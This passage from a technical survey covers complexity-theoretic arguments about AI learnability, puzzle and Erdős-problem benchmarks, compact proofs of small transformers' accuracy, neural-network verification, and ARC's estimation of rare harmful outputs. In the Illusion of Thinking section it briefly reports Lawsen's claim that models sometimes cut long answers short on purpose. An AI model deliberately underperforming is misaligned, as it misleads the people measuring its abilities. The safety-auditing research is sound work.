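The third kind of argument is that even if a human-like program exists, nobody can find it in a reasonable time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI from data. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

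Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people would show 10 of them, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The program only has to beat random guessing by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as the descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. The learning method only needs to succeed with probability δ(n), which may shrink in the same way.

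Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even with perfect data and a very low target, the engineer's task is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in polynomial time. Like other results based on NP-hardness, this assumes that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, including algorithms that make random choices.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We get samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and we know that one of two cases holds. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the engineer's δ(n). With n = 100 and δ = ½, the limit is a success rate of about 50.1%. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is intractable.

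Now suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour in that situation, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so guessing succeeds half the time.
2. Run the learning method on the samples several times, and test each resulting program on fresh samples.
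3. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will find one that beats chance in at least some runs. The method can't find such a program if none exists, and testing on fresh samples identifies any program that only memorised its data. The procedure would therefore be fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

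van Rooij and colleagues draw strong conclusions from this. They write that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind, that its errors will occur in exponentially many situations, and that the same holds for broad abilities such as language or reasoning. If an AI system seems human-like, in their view, the testers haven't been critical enough. That last claim makes the conclusion hard to refute by testing, since they can attribute any good result to a weak test.

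### The distribution in the proof

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects to how the proof by van Rooij and colleagues uses the distribution D. They describe the task with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof the learning method receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The contradiction therefore requires a method that learns from every distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour but fails on these artificial samples would not contradict Hirahara's theorem.

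The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a small, fast program could produce. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The mathematics is the same if D is the distribution of labelled photographs in ImageNet, so the same argument would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks do it well. The argument would also apply to sorting images into bright and dark by their average brightness, which is trivial to learn.

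van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from, not all distributions. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes very little. A fast program can also produce strings that no person would ever write, or apply a cryptographic function that nobody can reverse. Human behaviour, by contrast, is highly structured. Records of people's chess moves, for example, have to follow the rules of chess.

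Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of "human-like", since nobody can reduce a problem to one that has no precise statement. Another route is to find a human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, perhaps including ones that are hard to infer from their results. But if the data include their written working, learning may become easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning is impossible for a reason that has little to do with human intelligence.

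A proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency towards some solutions over others. Image networks like those that succeeded on ImageNet are built on the assumption that the same small patterns can appear anywhere in a picture. That assumption makes photographs much easier to learn from but would be useless for many other kinds of data. An unknown method might have a bias that suits human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a method exists, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

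The theorem's low target also weakens its conclusion. Suppose a situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next word a person wrote. Language models predict that word far better than a random choice from the vocabulary, so they already meet the standard on this part of human behaviour for texts of the lengths people actually write. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns situations of ever greater length, but it does conflict with the claim that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard.

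*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a later paper on Guerzhoy's site, sorts arguments against language models by the limit they invoke, such as uncomputability, intractability, or a design that can't represent the solution. It finds that even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from proofs, usually because cognitive science can't yet supply the definitions they need or because worst-case results don't settle the average case. It still recommends stating them formally, because doing so exposes hidden assumptions.

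### From a class of systems to one trained model

An upper bound on a class covers every model in the class, whatever its weights. If TC⁰ is smaller than L, then no transformer that answers in one pass can solve the box puzzle at every length. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail, which is needed to predict its performance. With the doubling method, 20 layers are enough to follow any trail that fits in a prompt of a million tokens, so the bound is compatible with perfect performance on every trail that a model with that prompt limit could receive.

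If a 20-layer model fails on trails of 50 boxes, the limits of TC⁰ can't be the reason, because other weights would solve the puzzle. Training didn't find those weights, and the theorems about TC⁰ don't cover training. The theorems also can't explain the errors that language models make with long numbers, because addition and multiplication are both in TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal's positive result also concerns what a transformer could do with suitable weights. They construct a transformer that reads the description of a threshold circuit in its prompt, together with an input, and computes the circuit's output without error. They chose its weights by hand. A model trained on ordinary text has the same general design, but it may follow such instructions badly.

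Merrill and Sabharwal suggest training a transformer on a problem that theorists believe to lie outside TC⁰, then testing it on harder instances than it was trained on. If it solved them all, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC⁰ after all, and evidence that the model had learned a general method. If it failed, we would learn much less, because the cause could be the limits of TC⁰, the training data, or a training method that settled on a shortcut.

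## Tests whose difficulty is set by complexity theory

Merrill and Sabharwal's proposed experiment, which trains a transformer on a problem and then tests it on harder instances, needs problems whose difficulty a tester can raise. Several groups have built tests from such problems. A program generates the items, a mathematical property sets how hard they are supposed to be, and another program checks the answers. The first program can always generate new items, so the test can't be leaked, and nobody has to judge how difficult the items are. It is less clear whether the mathematical property matches what is difficult for AI systems.

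### Expressions as circuits

Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, propose grading problems in arithmetic and algebra by their circuits. An algebraic circuit works like a Boolean circuit, except that its gates add and multiply numbers. For example, (a + b) × (c + d) becomes

```
a   b   c   d
 \ /     \ /
  +       +
   \     /
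    \   /
     \ /
      ×
```

Ito and colleagues define a circuit's size as its number of connections, not gates, and its depth as the number of connections on the longest path from an input to the output. The circuit for (a + b)(c + d) has size 6 and depth 2. Multiplying out the brackets gives ac + ad + bc + bd, which always has the same value but takes four multiplications and three additions. Its size is 14, and its depth is 3 if we add the products in pairs. Size and depth therefore describe one way of computing an answer, and the same answer can have circuits of very different sizes.

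To test generalisation, a tester might train a model on random expressions of size 14 and depth 3, then test it on expressions of size 30 and depth 4. Every operation in the test must also appear in training, so that only the structure is new. The model passes if its accuracy on the larger expressions is above 1 − ε, for some small ε. Ito and colleagues use the term "circuit divergence" for the difference between the training and test circuits, and measure it separately for size, depth, polynomial degree, number of variables and range of the numbers.

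Measuring size and depth separately can help explain a failure. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions with two inputs each, so the size is 14. The depth is 3 if we add the numbers in pairs, but 7 if we add them one after another. A model that can add them in pairs but not one after another has trouble with long chains of steps, not with the amount of arithmetic. However, Ito and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not follow the circuit it is given, and it can add the numbers in any order, whatever the brackets suggest.

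The measure also doesn't capture the well-known difficulty of adding long numbers. The circuit for adding two numbers has size 2 and depth 1 whether they have one digit or 50, yet transformers often fail on numbers longer than those they trained on. Ito and colleagues note that long addition needs further operations, such as carrying, which their circuits leave out. A Boolean circuit for addition would include these operations.

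Since a language model with a calculator can evaluate any expression made of numbers, one suggestion is to use variables. The model could decide whether (x + 1)(x − 1) and x² − 1 are equal, or expand and factorise longer polynomials. Existing algebra software can generate such problems and check the answers. A model with access to that software could also solve many of the problems, so the tester still has to control which tools the model uses.

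Ito and colleagues' article is a proposal, and they say it is unclear whether circuit complexity will match how AI systems generalise. Outsiders also can't calculate the divergence for commercial language models, because they don't know the training data. For these models, Ito and colleagues suggest putting solved examples from one class of circuits in the prompt and testing the model on another class. This shows how far the model generalises from the prompt, but the model may already have seen the harder class in training.

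### Problems sorted by class

*NPHardEval* (2023) sorts its nine reasoning tasks by complexity class into P, NP-complete and NP-hard problems, and each task has ten levels of difficulty. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP but don't have to belong to NP. For example, deciding whether a round trip through a given set of cities can be under 1,000 kilometres is NP-complete, and finding the shortest trip is NP-hard. The benchmark compared 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, and its makers planned to replace the items regularly to keep them out of training data.

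An item from an NP-hard task can be easy, as with short subset-sum lists. A round trip through eight cities has only 2,520 possible routes. Finding the quickest route between two points on a map with a million junctions takes far more work, although that problem is in P. If a model does worse on the NP-hard tasks, the cause could be the complexity class, longer prompts, longer answers or less familiar puzzles. The ten levels are more informative because they change the size of the problem within one task.

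### Random formulas near the threshold

Theorists know quite precisely where the hard instances of 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, are. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as (a OR b OR NOT c), each with three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) and its successor *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) test language models on random 3-SAT formulas, because the ratio of clauses to variables controls the formulas' difficulty.

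Each clause rules out one in eight of the possible assignments, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has, on average, 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions. With 20 variables, the average is about 5,000 solutions for 40 clauses, 12 for 85 and 0.000003 for 200. Almost any search soon finds a solution when there are few clauses, and contradictions appear quickly when there are many. The hardest formulas are in between, near 4.267 clauses per variable, where a large random formula is as likely to have a solution as not.

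The ratio shows which formulas are hardest for a given number of variables, but not how hard they are. With 20 variables, even a formula at the threshold is easy for a computer.

A model can also take a shortcut by answering "yes" whenever the ratio is below 4.267 and "no" whenever it is above. It will almost always be right far from the threshold and right about half the time near it, so its accuracy will follow the expected pattern of easy, hard and easy again, although it never searches for a solution. A better test asks the model for the assignment itself, which a program can check in one pass through the clauses. This works only for formulas that have a solution, because nobody knows a way to give a short proof for every formula that has none.

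### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, a team at Apple used puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
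- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a line swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. Once the puzzles became too hard, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting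 the solution method in the prompt didn't help, which is surprising because following a method should be easier than finding one.

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be reaching fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to Claude Opus, blamed the experiment's design. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so 12 disks is the most a model can solve within 64,000 tokens. Some River Crossing items also had no solution, because a boat for three people can't carry six or more pairs across under the rules, and every model scored zero on them. Shojaee and colleagues later limited their experiments to 12 disks and fewer than six pairs.

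Those corrections don't explain the failures at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the failures start well below the token limit, and argues that models sometimes cut long answers short on purpose.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output limits explain models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often got stuck in loops of legal moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the one-pass test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models and found that no answers were cut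 off. Output limits therefore can't be the whole explanation.

A small, constant error rate per move can also look like a collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The last column shows how often a model would solve the whole puzzle if it got each move right 99.33% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
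| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine, which fits this calculation, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results don't. It got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both. The size of the puzzle seems to have affected the accuracy of individual moves too.

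All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact breaking points are out of date.

### Long answers and hard problems

A simple rule solves Tower of Hanoi. Every odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction and returning to the first peg after the last. Every even-numbered move is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, but a program of a few lines can print it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Long solutions to this puzzle test whether a model can apply a rule thousands of times without losing track.

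In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B lost track of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It made 22 correct moves, then tried an illegal one, putting disk 5 on top of disk 3. At move 63 it wrote that the puzzle was solved, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Most answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm success rate. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. The objection is fair, but their own test has a similar limitation, since a model that knows the rule can still fail by making one slip in the 255 moves needed for eight disks. Anyone making a claim about a model's ability at Tower of Hanoi has to specify whether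 the model had to list the moves or write a program.

Larger instances of River Crossing can be easier than smaller ones. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair per trip. Everyone stays with their own agent, so no rule is broken, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved this reliably. With a boat for three, pairs have to split up, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that four or five pairs were hardest.

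Difficulty also depends on exactly what the question asks. In Blocks World with enough space, we can always unstack every block and build the new stacks from the bottom up, but finding the shortest solution is NP-hard. Lawsen points out that the Apple prompt asked for the shortest solution while the checking program accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the instructions had a much harder problem than it needed to solve to be marked correct.

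### What is hard for a trained model

Even an exact measure of an instance's difficulty would describe the work an algorithm has to do, and a trained model may not use that algorithm. River Crossing with three pairs has at most 128 possible positions, because each of the six people and the boat is on one of two banks. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 6,561 positions, so a simple search program would have less work to do on the river puzzle. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi, while in River Crossing it typically went wrong after about four.

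Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer River Crossing puzzles because these are rarer on the web. They conclude that computational complexity alone can't show which of two problems is harder for a language model, and they use it only to compare sizes of the same puzzle. Even that comparison can fail, as it does with the four-person boat.

*The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest description of a system that reaches a given score on it, averaged over all possible scores. This is closer to what testers want to know than a measure based on the algorithm, but it can't be computed exactly. Pereyda and Holder's approximations depend on which kind of system they use as a baseline, and they have tried them only on simple tasks.

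### Hard to solve, cheap to check

Testers can also use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as subset sum and 3-SAT. Mathematical proofs are also hard to find but easy to check if they are written in a formal language. The checker for Lean, a programming language for such proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. This kind of check lets testers use problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer to leak.

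Some tests of this kind ask for an object, such as a graph or a formula, that a program can check. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems ask for a general proof, which no single object can supply, and that a program can confirm that an object works but can't tell whether one exists. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in its collection of such tests have no solution of the required form. Apple's River Crossing items had the same fault, but Epoch accepts it deliberately. A test in Lean avoids this by also accepting a proof that the conjecture is false.

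Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each, according to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, and that the proofs unambiguously resolved only four of them. Some statements covered one part of a problem or a variant of it. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the original problem.

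Requiring a formal proof can also hide mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page solution, which took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

### Results on the Erdős problems

Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 conjectures in Epoch's set from 652 that were still open. He chose those whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. A machine grades the answers, but the difficulty of the test depends on one expert's opinion.

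Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300, 72 hours, no internet access and an offline library of mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its update, 5.1.

Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. It also disproved a third in this run, but that result did not count because it cost $405.

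The third conjecture dates from 1931 and concerns sets in which every subset has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 is one example, and 3, 5, 6, 7 is another whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It solved one of them in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three, so a score from single attempts depends partly on luck. All the attempts cost a total of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The 3% score therefore applies to one budget, and nobody has yet measured systematically how the score grows with spending.

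The test makes failures public, which company announcements often don't. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results in August 2026 on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. In October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the model solved 372 of the 4,000 problems it attempted, about 9%, with machine-checkable proofs for only 127. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes some of the results as progress rather than full solutions. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, notes that OpenAI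 has since withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, all three from a group without Lean proofs.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them through OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. None of the models Epoch had tested by then had training data recent enough to include the solutions. For later models, Epoch can drop the solved conjectures and compare all models on the rest, but this shrinks the test each time, whereas a generator of circuits or formulas can always produce new problems. According to Hindustan Times, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new methods or understanding.

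## Proving a network's accuracy from its weights

The Lean proofs in the Erdős tests are about mathematics, but researchers who can read a network's weights can also try to prove theorems about the network itself, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of its possible inputs". The theorem about hidden failures doesn't rule this out, because it covers only black-box testers, but such a proof can take too much calculation to be feasible.

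### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved theorems of this kind for very small transformers. Each transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, no feedforward network, and 8,320 weights. The researchers trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting points. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

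Each proof combines a program that calculates a number b from a network's weights with an argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The argument holds for any weights in a network of this design, so running the program on a particular network proves that its accuracy is at least b. Almost all of the proof's length comes from running the program, so Gross and colleagues measure the length by counting arithmetic operations.

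The simplest program tries every list. "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" uses mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from the weights which algorithm a network has learned, to find faster programs. These transformers give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the list 12, 50, 49, 20, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention, the 49 gets 23% and the others get almost nothing. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

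### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

The next proof uses the fact that attention is a weighted average. In the list 12, 50, 30, 20, the network answers from the last position, so the proof handles the largest number and the last one separately, which leaves 12 and 30. If the network is right when both of these are 12, and also when both are 30, the averaging guarantees that it is right on the original list. The proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, so it only has to check combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), and the computation needed grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

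Proofs that take less computation consider only two numbers at a time. They split the calculation into parts and add up the worst case for each part, which can give a bound that is far too low. Suppose one part contributes 0 when the largest number is A and 10 when it is B, while another contributes 10 or 12 for A and 0 or 2 for B. The true total is never below 10, but adding the separate minima gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by first moving the second part's averages, 11 for A and 1 for B, into the first part. The first part is then 11 in both cases, the second varies by at most 1 either way, and the bound rises to 10. They call this the "mean+diff trick".

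They tried 102 proof strategies on all 151 networks. The table gives the average results for some of them.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Pairs, with the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Pairs, simplified attention, careful error bound | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
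| Pairs, simplified attention, crude error bound | 2²² | 28.4% |

The estimate for trying every list looks high. Even at 100,000 operations per list, which is generous for a network this small, the total would be 1.7 trillion. That is still about 50,000 times as many operations as the three-number proof needs, and the ratio grows with the length of the list. By the growth rates that Gross and colleagues give, adding a fifth number multiplies the operations needed to try every list by 80 and those needed for the three-number proof by about 1.6.

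Random sampling compares better with the proof. With 738 random tests, it can estimate any network's accuracy to within five points, with 95% confidence. Here those tests would take at most 74 million operations, roughly as many as the three-number proof. But the proof doesn't have a 5% chance of being wrong, and it identifies particular lists on which the network can't fail, including lists nobody has run.

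The proofs also provide a way to check explanations of networks. If an explanation is wrong or incomplete, a proof built on it must use a worst-case bound for the missing part, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose. In experiments by Gross and colleagues, the guarantees were generally tighter for networks that more closely followed the simple rule of giving larger numbers more attention.

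### Errors that add up

The rule is only approximately true, even though its main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. A proof that replaces the exact attention scores with the rule has to account for the difference. Gross and colleagues could do this when they simplified the scores as a whole. When they instead tried to simplify each of the matrices that the network multiplies to get the scores, the individual errors were still small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

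This is a general problem with adding up errors. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1, their total can reach 100, but independent random errors usually add up to about 10. Unless a proof can show that the errors don't all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 100. In the transformers, the only way Gross and colleagues found to show this was to multiply out the matrices, which is the work they wanted to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Larger networks have more layers in which this problem could arise.

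### Exact verification

Other methods check a network without requiring anyone to understand how it works. For example, they can check whether any input in a given range can produce a forbidden output. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

One way to see why is that ReLU units can act as logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is "a AND b", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is "a OR b". A network can therefore represent any 3-SAT formula, and asking whether some input makes it output 1 amounts to asking whether the formula has a solution. (The full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

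The obvious method splits the problem into cases. Each unit is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network is a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check.

Reluplex avoids most of these cases. It starts with only the linear equations, temporarily allowing mismatches between the inputs and outputs of the ReLU units, and then repairs them. It also calculates limits on each unit's input. Suppose a unit receives 2a + b + 4, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Its input is at least 1, so the unit is always active and needs no split. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. Katz and colleagues used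 it to prove properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which image classifiers often use.

The size of network for which researchers can prove a guarantee depends on what the guarantee covers. Much of this work proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to one input don't change the answer. Verifiers newer than Reluplex have done this for image networks with millions of weights. Proofs that use the weights to establish accuracy over a whole task family seem to have been limited to networks with thousands or tens of thousands of weights, like those Gross and colleagues studied. Trying every input works for a network of any size, but only on small task families. Nobody seems to have used a language model's weights to prove a non-trivial guarantee about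 its performance on open-ended tasks.

### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit unrelated to ARC Prize, helped fund the work on compact proofs, but its main research aims for a good estimate from the weights instead of a proven guarantee. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the trouble with proofs is that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, each digit seems to appear equally often in π, but nobody has proved this. Similarly, small errors in a network may look unrelated even if nobody can prove that they are.

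*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, proposes assuming a lack of structure by default, so that a heuristic estimator treats two quantities as independent until someone supplies an argument that they are related. Mathematicians already reason this way informally. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) mentions that Terence Tao used such reasoning to argue for the ABC conjecture, a claim about whole numbers.

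ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Testers can estimate this from about three million samples, one million for each condition, while seeing a single catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. However, if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. The accuracy of a heuristic estimate depends on how well the search finds such connections, and the estimate has no error bound that would reveal a missed one.

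ARC measures progress by comparing its estimates with those from random sampling. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the network's output. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that lets an estimator do at least as well in the time that N runs take. Because an explanation could just state the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

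The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure and may not generalise from examples. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, and nothing is known about its structure except a rough argument that its average output is 0. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and use an average of 0 for the rest, so its estimate would be far too low if the network always outputs 1. ARC expects that in such cases a short explanation exists and that an algorithm could build it during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. Neither claim has been proved, and the approach depends on both.

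### Estimating rare outputs

The main use ARC has in mind is estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to turn up in tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests this on transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu and Hilton generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often the model's top prediction for the next token would be a chosen one. They ran 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples.

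They compared four methods:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes input tokens more common if they push the model towards the target, then reweights the results, like the test that drew on several hospitals' questions. It changes the odds for each position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) walks through the space of inputs, changing one token at a time, and can therefore find combinations of tokens that matter together.
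- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) looks at the model's internal numbers just before the output. It splits each sample into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. In this way, 65,536 samples would give 4.3 billion artificial ones.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score, and reads off how often the gap would close.

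Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the score penalizes falsely reassuring estimates more heavily. The two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, both beat QLD, which beat GLD. GLD did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. ITGIS was better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

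Importance sampling, however, has to find an input that produces the rare output, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input for a given output is infeasible, but estimating the output's probability is easy if we treat the function as random. This is why they remain interested in methods like QLD. Training a model to reduce the estimate from such a method could also make bad behaviour less likely, even when nobody can find an example to train on.

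The score used in the comparison is infinite when a method returns zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in real use. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

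They also introduce a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages, with one sample in ten passing each stage. The method works on the model's internal numbers, and at each stage it keeps the samples closest to producing the target. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate, so someone auditing for catastrophes might prefer it.

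All these experiments concern a single output token on random strings. The behaviour that worries people, such as carrying out a harmful plan, takes many steps and depends on realistic inputs.

### Random networks and trained ones

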